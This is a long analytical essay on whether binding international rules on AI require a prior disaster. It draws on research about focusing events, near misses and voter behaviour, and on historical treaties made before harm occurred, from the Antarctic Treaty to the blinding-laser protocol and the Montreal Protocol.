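Disasters draw attention, but laws do not always follow. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, used natural disasters and industrial accidents as examples and found that most focusing events change which issues dominate discussion in their field. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for years, but in 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which substantially changed how companies and the government prevent and respond to spills. School shootings in the United States also draw attention, but DeLeo and colleagues observe that they do not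 often change policy. The subject is so divisive that advocates fill the debate with their own accounts of the cause and the remedy.

Birkland argues that focusing events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but "do not by themselves create new politics and policies". Opponents of a reform know that the window for it is short, so they try to delay it until attention turns to the cost. Legislators can also respond by putting more money into existing programmes without asking whether they work. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which one-off events tended not to open windows for reform at all, and change came as experience of a problem accumulated. This gives some reason to doubt that a single AI disaster would be enough to produce binding rules.

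### What voters reward

Voters might give elected officials a reason to prevent disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether they do. The study combined results from the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in some 3,100 counties with records of federal disaster spending and estimates of damage from natural disasters. Its method compares each county with itself over time and adjusts for nationwide swings, so a county that always votes Republican or always floods does not distort the result.

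Healy and Malhotra found that federal disaster relief won votes for the president's party. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there on average. They estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending, such as flood control, won no votes that they could detect, even though by their estimate each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and was worth about $15 over its whole life. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief but only $195 million on preparedness.

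These figures support premise 2 less than they first appear to. They suggest why elected governments neglect a danger until it has struck, but in the data the neglect continued after disasters. Where damage was greater, relief spending rose but preparedness spending did not increase significantly, even though federal policy until 1995 directed some preparedness money to places that had recently suffered a disaster.

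Voters also rewarded only relief paid directly to people, not help shared by a whole community, such as money for clearing debris. A safety rule for AI companies would also be a shared benefit, and voters wouldn't notice it if it worked. But a rule costs taxpayers much less than a flood barrier, and voters might punish a government that refused to regulate an industry after a disaster. Healy and Malhotra studied spending, not regulation, so their results don't rule this out.

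### Why near misses teach less than disasters

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people often learn the wrong lesson from near misses, which reveal a danger without doing the harm. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which chance helped to avert failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about the same as the successful one, but gave different ratings to the manager who had failed.

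In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. At NASA, for example, foam insulation had struck space shuttles on many flights without destroying one, and managers came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a foam strike led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven.

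Whether a near miss leads to complacency or action depends partly on how people interpret it, according to *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012). People who think of it as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger the next time, while people who see that only luck saved them have a reason to take precautions. The Cuban missile crisis was the second kind of near miss for Kennedy and Khrushchev, who knew how close they had come to war and had the authority to sign an agreement. Much of the evidence comes from hypothetical decisions, however, and governments may respond differently because intelligence services, opposition parties and journalists may contest a comforting interpretation.

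### What only a disaster can supply

A disaster contributes more to Kingdon's problem stream than a forecast or a near miss does, because it is hard to deny. It does not supply the proposal that the policy stream needs. It may change the politics, but it may do so in favour of relief rather than binding rules, or only give each side a new argument.

AI can attract political attention without a disaster. The Option Space treats the release of ChatGPT as an early warning shot, although it did no large-scale harm. The chatbot had 100 million users within two months, and the resulting interest contributed to changes in the draft EU AI Act and to the creation of government institutes for testing AI. But governments still lacked a reason to make concessions, and no binding international agreement followed.

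A disaster can weaken people who could veto a deal, and this may be harder to achieve without a disaster than its other effects. Wilkinson and colleagues' Chatham House paper attributes this weakening to a temporary concentration of authority, like that of autumn 2008, when the US Treasury and Federal Reserve used extraordinary powers to prop up the banks. An election can also replace people who block decisions, but more slowly and only in one country at a time.

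Concentrated authority helps in regulating companies but is much less promising for limiting a government's own use of AI, because an emergency strengthens the officials the rule is supposed to restrain. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments changed binding law to extend financial monitoring and security cooperation, and many of the changes gave the state more power. A disaster caused by terrorists using AI could easily have the same result.

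### The financial crisis, two reactor accidents and a pandemic

Wilkinson and colleagues' strongest example is the 2007–08 financial crisis, which wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset value. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, created the Financial Stability Board to monitor the global financial system. The United States enacted the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. That December the Basel Committee, in which central banks and bank supervisors set common standards, published Basel III, which raised the capital that banks must hold against losses.

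Neither the Financial Stability Board nor Basel III was created by treaty. The Board's charter creates no legal obligations, and Basel III binds a bank only when national authorities write it into their own rules, which the major economies have largely done. The 2008 financial crisis therefore produced binding law within countries and voluntary coordination between them. Banks did have to accept holding more capital, which reduces the profit they can make on each dollar their shareholders invest.

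Still, the response was quick for such a complicated subject. Chatham House attributes this to the crisis hitting every major economy at once, in a way that experts already understood. Central banks and finance ministries were also in place to act. The paper adds that poorer countries also suffered from the crisis but had little influence over the new rules.

Three Mile Island shows that a disaster at home can change domestic law without any deaths. On 28 March 1979 a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down but released negligible radiation. About 140,000 people left the area, alarmed by contradictory official statements and perhaps by a film about a nuclear cover-up that had opened twelve days earlier. The US regulator then overhauled its requirements for operator training and emergency planning. The industry set up its own inspection body, which relies on peer pressure among plant owners.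 Other governments studied the American reports and improved their own training, but they wrote no treaty because, according to The Option Space, the accident had exposed failures that the United States could fix by itself.

Binding domestic rules do not always have to wait for mass casualties. The accident at Three Mile Island led to new rules in the United States, though it was closer to a scare than to a catastrophe. But the country already had a nuclear regulator with the power to impose new requirements, and no other government had to act.

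The Fukushima accident of March 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. The IAEA had more experience by then, and nobody doubted where the radiation had come from, but states agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Switzerland then proposed an amendment to the 1994 reactor safety treaty that would have required safety improvements at existing plants as well as better designs for new ones. In February 2015 the parties failed to agree on it and adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

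One reason may be that the easy gaps had already been filled. The duty to give notice of an accident, which places almost no burden on a careful operator, had existed since Chernobyl, and the remaining proposals required expensive work on old reactors. If this is right, a disaster makes states more willing to accept light obligations but has less effect on their willingness to accept heavy ones. The most ambitious AI proposals, such as a limit on the size of training runs, would place a heavy burden on the countries that lead in AI.

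The record for pandemics is more mixed. SARS, a respiratory disease that spread from China in 2003, killed fewer than a thousand people, and governments contained it within four months. In 2005 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised the International Health Regulations, which oblige countries to report dangerous outbreaks. The regulations are binding, although the WHO cannot punish a country that ignores them. They had been out of date for years and a revision was already under way, so SARS probably sped it up, much as Birkland would expect. The 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa led to many calls for better preparation but no new treaty.

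COVID-19 was far worse. Official counts exceed 7 million deaths, and Chatham House gives estimates of 19.2 to 36.3 million excess deaths. WHO members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty, amended the health regulations in 2024 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, without the United States. The Option Space calls it the first legally binding global treaty on pandemic preparedness. That is premature, because the agreement binds nobody until countries ratify it, and it could not open for signature until WHO members had also adopted an annex. The annex, which members left for further negotiation in May 2025, covers a difficult bargain in which countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and receive a share of the resulting vaccines.

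COVID-19 also fits Birkland's definition badly. DeLeo and colleagues point out that it was not sudden, did not surprise experts, and did not strike just one place. It dominated the news and the US Congress, but by early 2021 DeLeo and colleagues had seen no robust learning for future pandemics. Although the disaster was global, each government experienced it mainly as a national emergency. Governments argued over whether the virus came from an animal market or a laboratory, and rich countries secured vaccines for themselves first.

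WannaCry, malicious software that encrypted files for ransom, is the case in the Chatham House paper that most resembles an AI incident. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, disrupted hospitals across England and caused around $8 billion in damage worldwide. A security researcher stopped it by registering an internet domain name. Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but governments created very little internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan.

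### Natural disasters and policy in 85 countries

These cases are well known because of what happened afterwards. A better test would compare many countries to see whether policy changed more in those that suffered worse disasters. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) did this for 85 countries in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*.

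Nohrstedt and colleagues used governments' reports under the Hyogo Framework for Action, an international plan for reducing disaster risk. Each government scored its own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as setting up early-warning systems. The researchers measured policy change as the difference between a country's average score in 2007–2011 and its average in 2011–2015. They compared this change with the number of natural disasters in 2007–2011 and the deaths, people affected and economic losses from them. Because some countries have far more floods or earthquakes than others, they measured each country's disasters against its own long-term average.

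The correlation between disaster severity and policy change was very weak and slightly negative, and it stayed that way for different types of disaster and for baselines of 10, 20, 30 and 40 years. About three-quarters of the countries reported progress, but those with unusually severe disasters reported no more progress than the others. Chile and Japan, both rich countries, had suffered losses far above their averages. Chile's score rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest rise, but Japan's did not change, even though the 2011 earthquake and tsunami fell within the period.

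The result counts against the view that more harm produces more reform, but it is weaker evidence about galvanizing catastrophes. Australia's deaths were almost three times the usual number, but they totaled only 21, hardly enough to shock the political system. A study of average severity can easily miss an effect that appears only after the rarest and worst events, which are the ones the argument from history is about.

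The scores are also governments' ratings of their own general readiness for natural hazards, not a measure of binding law. Japan created a new nuclear regulator in September 2012 and introduced stricter reactor standards the following year, but neither change affected its score. Nohrstedt and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported data are subjective and that countries may interpret the indicators differently. But they argue that governments had little to gain by exaggerating, because the framework was voluntary and no money depended on the scores.

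### When a disaster leads to an agreement

If severity does not explain the difference, something about the circumstances must. The Option Space compares several historical cases and concludes that a warning shot is more likely to lead to an international agreement when five conditions are already in place:

1. An established institution has the expertise and standing to bring countries together.
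2. The cause of the harm is clear.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. Governments' interests are aligned.
5. A technical or political solution is ready.

Chernobyl met all five conditions. Three Mile Island did little harm outside the United States, and the origin of COVID-19 was in dispute while the great powers were at odds. The conditions fit these cases well, but that is to be expected because the newsletter derived them from the same cases. It chose the cases because they were well documented, often came up in discussions of AI and had varied outcomes. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so the four cases the newsletter examines in detail are too few to show which conditions are necessary, which merely help and which happened to be present.

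The fourth condition also nearly restates the result, since governments whose interests are aligned would be expected to agree. Fukushima, which the newsletter mentions only briefly, had a capable institution and a clear cause but did not produce a treaty. The Option Space itself calls its list "a rough map of what might matter, not a predictive model".

Chatham House, drawing on three cases of its own, also lists existing institutions and an undeniable problem as conditions, but adds that the harm should affect all major powers equally, so that none can gain from it or shift the blame. The financial crisis met that added condition. Chernobyl led to conventions even though its fallout landed mostly on the Soviet Union and its European neighbours and hardly affected the United States. Equal harm may therefore help without being necessary, at least for treaties that require as little as the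 Chernobyl conventions did.

Several of these conditions would probably be hard to meet after an AI disaster. If a system brought down a payment network, investigators would have to work out whether the model had malfunctioned, the company running it had set it up carelessly, or an attacker had misused it. The Option Space also finds no AI body that has both technical expertise and the standing to bring rival governments together. China and the United States could well blame each other.

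Binding rules would be even harder to get if obedient AI were misused. After Chernobyl, the Soviet government could blame the operators and the reactor's design, and accept new rules without admitting that it had intended harm. A government that had used AI to crush its opponents would have to condemn its own policy to accept rules against that use. Other countries could write a treaty without it, but the treaty would not bind the government that most needed restraining.

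### The disasters that led to nothing

Wilkinson and colleagues claim that durable regimes have rarely come from foresight alone, citing Chernobyl, the financial crisis and a few other crises. The three cases they study in detail are all crises too, so their comparison cannot show how often foresight succeeds or fails. They also claim that crises frequently produce governance "of some kind", though not reliably good governance. To support "frequently", they would have to count the crises that produced no governance.

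Researchers call this problem selection on the outcome. In the invented example near the start, 90 per cent of rules followed a disaster although disasters made no difference. In the next example, also invented, disasters make a large difference. Suppose 40 disasters have occurred, and states made treaties after 8 of them. Suppose also that experts foresaw 200 other risks that have not yet caused a disaster, and states made treaties about 2 of those.

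| Invented figures | Cases | Treaties | Share with a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster occurred | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Risk foreseen, no disaster | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Total | 240 | 10 | about 4% |

Disasters could make treaties much more likely without being necessary or sufficient for them. In this invented world, 8 of the 10 treaties followed a disaster, but states made the other 2 without one, so a historian who studied the treaties would be wrong to conclude that treaties need disasters. It would be just as wrong to expect a treaty after the next disaster, since 32 of the 40 disasters led to none. Yet a treaty is twenty times as likely after a disaster as without one.

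These figures offer some support to both sides of the AI debate. People who expect no treaty before a catastrophe would be right for 99 out of 100 foreseen risks. People who want to act early can answer that four out of five catastrophes fail to produce a treaty, so waiting for a catastrophe is unreliable as well as terrible. The two views conflict only if someone treats a treaty as impossible before a catastrophe, when the chance is 1 per cent, or as certain after one, when the chance is 20 per cent.

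The real denominators are unknown. A researcher could count disasters above some threshold of deaths or losses, though the count would depend on the threshold. Foreseen risks are much harder to count, because experts have warned about thousands of things, some of them trivial and some mistaken. If a stricter definition left 20 serious risks in the second row instead of 200, the same 2 treaties would cover 10 per cent of them, and a disaster would only double the chance of a treaty.

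Even correct totals would not show whether the disasters caused the rules. Governments might in any case have regulated the dangers that led to disasters, because those dangers are older, better understood or more widespread. A disaster may also draw attention away from other dangers that need rules just as badly. The twentyfold difference in the example is an average, so it would hide any difference between easy obligations, such as giving notice of an accident, and demanding ones, such as forgoing a weapon.

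## Binding treaties made before the harm occurred

The strong form of the argument from history fails if it applies to dangerous technology in general. Between 1959 and 2000, states concluded at least eight treaties usually described as anticipatory, covering Antarctica, outer space, the seabed, biological weapons, environmental warfare, blinding lasers, human cloning and genetically modified organisms. All eight bind the states that ratified them, though the consequences of breaking them are mild. An injured state can protest and demand reparation, and under several of the treaties it can complain to the UN Security Council.

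Defenders of the argument reply that these treaties banned things that nobody much wanted to do or could yet do. If so, they provide little evidence about AI, which companies and armies want badly and already use. The objection applies much more strongly to some of the eight treaties than to others.

### Antarctica, the seabed and the weather

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. It bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions, and the countries that run it may inspect one another's stations at any time. The treaty neither recognises nor cancels existing claims, and it bars new ones while it is in force.

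One objection is that the Antarctic Treaty only restricted things countries had little interest in doing. This is right about the military bans, since no army had much use for a base on the ice. It is less right about territory. The countries with claims wanted to own the land, and they gave up most of the rights of ownership, such as keeping other countries out. No country has turned Antarctica into a military base since.

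The Seabed Treaty of 1971 fits the objection well. It bars states from fixing nuclear weapons to the ocean floor more than 12 miles from shore. Neither superpower gave up anything it planned to build, and submarines already hid missiles better than seabed launchers would have, because they could move.

The 1977 convention on environmental modification is barely anticipatory. From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam to lengthen the rainy season and wash out enemy supply routes. Newspapers reported the operation in 1971, and a Senate committee questioned officials about it in 1974. The United States gave up an unproven technique, and the convention may not cover the cloud seeding it had done, because it forbids only hostile changes to the environment with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects.

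### Nuclear weapons in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature on 27 January 1967, bars states from putting nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon and from claiming territory there. The Soviet government had shown interest in putting such weapons in orbit. In 1961 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that the rockets used to carry cosmonauts could carry other loads to any place on Earth.

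Everyone involved also had some idea of what a nuclear explosion in space could do, because the United States had set off a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific in July 1962. Nobody died, but the explosion accidentally put out streetlights in Hawaii and left behind radiation that damaged several satellites, including Britain's first.

The case for giving up orbital bombs was mostly military. They would have cost more than ground-based missiles and been less accurate, and each would have passed over its target only at certain times. In September 1962 the US deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said that the United States had no programme to put such weapons in orbit. In October 1963 the UN General Assembly called on all states not to do so, and the treaty made that request legally binding.

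The Soviet Union kept the part of the orbital weapons option that it valued. From 1965 it tested a missile whose warhead would enter orbit and come down before completing it, so it could approach the United States from the south, where American radar was weakest. When US defence secretary Robert McNamara disclosed the system in November 1967, he said it did not violate the treaty because the warhead would not complete an orbit. The Soviet Union deployed the system from 1969 until 1983.

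The ban on claiming territory is a better example of self-restraint. When President Johnson proposed a treaty on the Moon in 1966, a Soviet probe had just made the first soft landing there and the Americans were spending heavily to land people first. Each government gave up the right to claim the Moon without knowing which of them would win the race.

No state is known to have broken the ban on orbital nuclear weapons, though no inspectors check satellites before launch. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit. Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted for the resolution and China abstained.

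In *The Study of International Regimes*, Levy, Young and Zurn (1996) define a regime as the agreed rules and practices that govern a subject between states. They infer that states are following the rules when clear violations are the exception, states harmed by a violation cite the rules in protest, and the accused state does not challenge the rules themselves. The ban on orbital nuclear weapons has met these criteria so far. Russia disputed the American accusation and did not claim a right to put the weapon in orbit.

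### Lasers that blind

The protocol on blinding laser weapons came closer to banning a weapon that soldiers already had. The Chinese arms company Norinco had built the ZM-87, a portable laser intended mainly to blind people. The US Army was about to start producing a rifle-mounted laser meant to disable enemy optical sights, and critics warned that it would also blind anyone looking through them.

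Sweden and Switzerland pressed for a ban on blinding laser weapons from 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 and published their findings in 1993. States adopted a protocol banning the weapons on 13 October 1995, and the Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser that same month. The protocol came into force in 1998. The Chinese manufacturer Norinco stopped producing its ZM-87 blinding laser in 2000, after making about 22. The United States joined the protocol in 2009.

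Blinding laser weapons were banned before any army had used them to blind soldiers en masse. Campaigners could point to a working product and a harm that people find easy to imagine. They could also appeal to self-interest, because once such lasers were for sale, the victims might be a country's own pilots or airliner crews.

Armies gave up a real but minor capability. The protocol bans only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, and it does not cover blindness that results incidentally from lawful uses. Soldiers may still use lasers for the purposes armies cared about, which were measuring range, guiding bombs and dazzling people temporarily. Compliance looks good, although the United States has accused Russian, Chinese and North Korean forces of using lasers that could injure the eye.

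The ban on blinding lasers is a protocol to the convention under which governments now discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The ban took nine years from the first Swedish and Swiss efforts. Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and more than a decade later they have not produced a treaty. The number of victims so far probably doesn't explain the difference, since blinding lasers had almost none when they were banned. Autonomous weapons are far more useful in war, and several of the largest armies are developing them.

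### Human cloning

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Less than a year later, the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, opened a protocol against human cloning for signature on 12 January 1998. It prohibits any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. Germany had already made human cloning a crime in its Embryo Protection Act of 1990.

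A demonstration in an animal was therefore enough to produce a binding treaty, but almost nobody wanted to do what the treaty banned. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and few doctors would have tried the procedure on women with that success rate. A handful of fertility doctors and one religious sect announced plans to clone people, but no government backed them.

Some scientists wanted to clone human embryos for research, without letting them develop into babies. The European protocol avoided the question of whether to ban this by leaving each country to define "human being", and the Netherlands declared that it understood the term to mean only someone who has been born. At the United Nations, France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against cloning babies in 2001. Almost every government opposed cloning babies, but the United States and others insisted that the treaty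 also ban cloning embryos, which Britain and other countries wanted to permit for research. The talks failed over this disagreement, and in 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

Nobody has verified the birth of a cloned human, even in countries with no law against it. The protocol may partly explain this, but the danger and inefficiency of the procedure are probably the larger reasons.

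### Genetically modified organisms

Of the eight treaties, only the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms threatened a large existing industry. By 1999, about half the soybeans American farmers planted were genetically modified. The protocol, adopted on 29 January 2000, lets a country refuse imports of living modified organisms even when the science on their risks is uncertain. Exporters of seed and other living modified organisms meant for release into the environment need the importing country's consent before the first shipment.

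The United States, Canada, Australia, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, all exporters of farm products, negotiated as a group and won much lighter rules for grain sold as food or animal feed, but most of them still did not join. The United States is not a party to the parent treaty on biodiversity, and Canada and Argentina signed the protocol but never ratified it. Most of the more than 170 parties are importers, which gave up little in exchange for the right they gained.

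Governments that act early cannot know whether they have prevented a disaster, as the protocol also shows. States wrote its rules for a harm that had not occurred and that, for food at least, may never occur. Most scientific bodies that have since examined approved genetically modified foods have found them no riskier than ordinary ones.

### Biological weapons and the Soviet breach

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, including their development and possession. It is doubtful that it counts as a treaty made before the harm, since Japanese forces had spread plague in Chinese cities during the Second World War. But no such attack had happened for a generation, and none prompted the talks.

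President Nixon made the Biological Weapons Convention possible by ending the American offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. His advisers thought biological weapons were slow and unpredictable in battle, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter attack. It also had an interest in keeping poorer countries from acquiring cheap weapons of mass destruction. Negotiators dealt with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which both superpowers wanted to keep. The chemical treaty took until 1993, after Iraq had used gas on a large scale against Iran.

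The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Wasil and colleagues describe Biopreparat, an organisation that ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. It stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the programme's scale only after two of its scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

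The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to send to Sverdlovsk. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Since 1987 parties have been expected to report each year on their laboratories and on unusual outbreaks of disease, but a government hiding a weapons programme can submit false reports. Experts began studying possible verification measures in 1991, and in 2001 the United States rejected the protocol that later talks had produced.

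Wasil and colleagues give two reasons for the rejection. The American negotiator said the measures would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities", and the United States worried that inspectors would expose companies' secrets. Inspections strict enough to catch a cheat would have exposed more secrets, and any inspection of AI laboratories would face the same trade-off.

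Strict inspection doesn't guarantee compliance either. Under the 1993 chemical treaty, one member can demand a surprise inspection of another, which has no right to refuse. Inspectors found that Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013. But they did detect the violations, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's rights in the organisation, whereas nobody imposed any similar penalty for Biopreparat.

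### What is left of the objection

| Treaty | Had the harm occurred? | Did a powerful party give up something it valued? | Have parties complied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | No, apart from minor clashes | Partly: claimants lost most of the use of their claims | Yes |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | No, though a 1962 test had damaged satellites | Little in weapons; more in claims to the Moon | Yes, as far as is known |
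| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | No | No | Yes, as far as is known |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes, in the 1940s | The US, a little; the Soviet Union only on paper | No: Biopreparat |
| Environmental modification convention, 1977 | Yes, on a small scale | Very little | Yes, as far as is known |
| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | Hardly | Yes, but something small | Mostly, with some accusations |
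| Cloning protocol, 1998 | No | No | Yes, but so have countries outside it |
| Cartagena Protocol, 2000 | No | Exporters would have, but most stayed out | Broadly, among those that joined |

The objection does not apply to every treaty in the table, but none of the eight is a clear case of leading powers giving up something they valued highly before any harm occurred and then complying. The laser protocol comes closest, but the option it removed was minor. The ozone treaty is a more serious candidate because the chemicals it restricted were already profitable.

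One problem with using these results against early action, however, is that people judge an option's worth partly by whether anyone has it. In 1995 blinding lasers had few defenders because only a few companies made them and no army had trained thousands of soldiers to use them. Without a ban, they might have had many more defenders ten years later, and historians might now list them among the weapons that were too useful to ban. If so, early bans are easy partly because of their timing. That helps anyone who wants to ban an AI application that does not yet exist, as long as no government is counting on having it, but it helps little with applications that already have users.

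### Why some negotiations succeed

Young (2009), in *The politics of international regime formation*, an article first printed in 1989, asked why governments agree on some cross-border problems and fail on others that look much the same. Oran Young, a political scientist then at Dartmouth College, thought the usual models of bargaining assumed too much, either that a dominant state imposes the rules or that each party knows every possible deal and what it would gain from each. He proposed a model he called "institutional bargaining", in which the parties need near-unanimity and do not know the full range of possible deals. They therefore have a reason to look for arrangements that suit everyone as well as to fight over shares.

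From this he derived hypotheses about when talks succeed. He expected success to be more likely when the parties cannot tell how a rule will affect them, and when a proposal looks fair to all of them. A simple solution, a workable way to check compliance and an effective leader should also help. He thought outside shocks help too, because talks tend to degenerate into haggling until something gives the parties a reason to stop delaying. His examples of such shocks were Chernobyl and the discovery of the hole in the ozone layer.

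Young's hypothesis about shocks supports the weak form of the argument from history. A shock raises the chance of agreement, but it is one condition among several, and it may lower that chance once a treaty exists. Northern fur seal numbers fell sharply in the 1980s, and American campaigners concluded that the treaty protecting the seals was inadequate. Young noted a widespread belief that this was why the United States refused to ratify a 1984 protocol extending the treaty.

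In *Polar Politics*, Young and Osherenko (1993) and their contributors tested a common list of hypotheses, including these, about power, interests, knowledge and circumstances against five negotiations over the far north. Four had produced agreements, on fur seals, polar bears, the Svalbard islands and the ozone layer. The fifth concerned Arctic haze, a form of air pollution for which no Arctic agreement existed.

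The cases gave little support to the idea that a single dominant state must supply the rules. Levy and colleagues, drawing on this and other research, add that one or more individuals provided leadership at turning points in virtually every successful negotiation. They conclude that there are several routes to an agreement and advise against spending much effort looking for necessary conditions. If they are right, a disaster is unlikely to be necessary either. But with only five cases, one of them a failure, it is hard to tell what separates failure from success.

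The northern cases also show how varied shocks can be. In the fur seal case the shock was the harm itself. Hunters had killed so many seals at sea that the herds were collapsing when four governments banned the practice in 1911. In the Svalbard case the shock had nothing to do with the islands. Governments were discussing how to run them in 1914 when the First World War interrupted the talks for six years, and the 1920 treaty was radically different from the earlier proposals. Good news can have a similar effect. In the 1970s the Soviet Union wanted to appear cooperative during wider talks on European security, and according to Levy and colleagues this helped produce a 1979 convention on air pollution.

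### The veil of uncertainty

The first of Young's conditions comes from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, who called it a "veil of uncertainty". It resembles the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which imaginary people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be. Brennan and Buchanan's negotiators know who they are but not how a general rule will affect them over many years. The longer and more generally the rule applies, the less they can predict this, so they have a selfish reason to choose a rule that treats everyone fairly.

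Two rival states may both prefer a treaty until one becomes likely enough to win. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that they compete for a technology. The winner gains 6 units and the loser loses 10, compared with a treaty under which neither builds it. A state that expects to win with probability *p* gains on average 6*p* − 10(1 − *p*) by refusing the treaty. At *p* = 0.5 this is −2, so both states prefer the treaty. If one state's probability of winning rises to 0.7, it gains 1.2 on average without the treaty and refuses it, while its rival loses 5.2. The leader is better off refusing once its chance of winning exceeds 10/16, or 62.5 per cent.

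The rival could still pay the leader to accept the treaty. It would be willing to pay up to 5.2 units to avoid the race, and the leader needs only a little more than 1.2. The fur seal treaty included a payment of this kind. Japan and Canada gave up hunting at sea in return for a share of the skins that the United States and Russia took on land. If losing were worse, the leader would also accept the treaty at a higher chance of winning. For example, if the loser could never recover and so lost 30 units, the leader would accept until its chance of winning passed 83 per cent. But if each state believes that it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, both will refuse, although at least one of them must be wrong.

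Although uncertainty about who will gain from a rule makes agreement easier, agreement is harder when governments doubt that the other side will still honour the rule in four years. Leopoldo Biffi of the Geneva Graduate Institute found that countries with more uncertain domestic politics were less likely to sign preferential trade agreements, which give members better terms than outsiders get. Negotiators who did sign wrote in safeguards against a later backlash at home.

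### Which of these conditions AI meets

States gave up little they valued in the treaties they kept, but the most capable AI is already valuable to companies, armies and police forces. Negotiators have often dealt with this problem by banning only the part that nobody wanted. They banned biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and banned lasers designed to blind permanently but not those that dazzle temporarily. Something similar may be possible for AI. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. That is a pledge and not a treaty, but both sides could make it legally binding without giving up much. Such a treaty would be worth having, but it would be little evidence of whether they would accept limits on building more capable systems.

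The small number of leading states is more promising. Wasil and colleagues treat the United States and China as the two that matter most, and suggest that an agreement between them could borrow from the treaties on nuclear missiles. Two governments can agree more easily than a hundred, but their agreement can also collapse more easily, as those missile treaties did. Other countries would also have to live with a deal that suited the two leaders.

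Verifying AI rules looks closer to verifying limits on biological weapons than to verifying the Antarctic Treaty. Antarctic stations and data centres are both hard to hide, but visitors can look around a station, whereas someone walking through a data centre cannot tell what its chips are computing. Wasil and colleagues discuss giving inspectors access to code, or building hardware that alerts an authority when it detects unauthorised use. Vermeer argues that rules work best when they control physical things. He thinks AI might suit nuclear-style governance if it poses serious risks and needs large resources and equipment that inspectors can monitor. If dangerous AI becomes widely accessible, he considers genetic engineering the better model, where controls on equipment matter less.

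Obedient AI would make treaty violations harder to detect than Biopreparat was. The Soviet programme needed more than 50,000 people, and the world learned about it because two of them defected and talked. A government that used obedient AI for secret weapons research, or to watch its own citizens, would need fewer people, so there would be fewer potential defectors. The parties to an AI treaty would need another source of information.

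The veil of uncertainty is probably the condition most sensitive to time. While neither the United States nor China is sure which of them will lead, each has some reason to accept limits that apply equally to both. That reason weakens as one pulls ahead, or as each becomes convinced that it will. The comparison with the Moon in 1966 is imperfect, because whoever landed first could not use the landing to stop the other from following. A state that expected AI to give it a permanent advantage would have more to gain by refusing limits, but its rival, having more to fear, might offer more to get them.

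Inside a democracy, the uncertainty is different and may last longer. A party in power does not know who will control the government's AI after the next election, so it has a reason to limit how any government may use AI, unless it comes to believe it will not have to give up power.

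## The Montreal Protocol: foresight or response to a crisis

Unlike most of what the eight anticipatory treaties banned, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were valuable. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, plastic foam and aerosol cans, and to clean circuit boards. The largest producer, DuPont, sold about $600 million worth a year. In the Montreal Protocol, signed on 16 September 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs.

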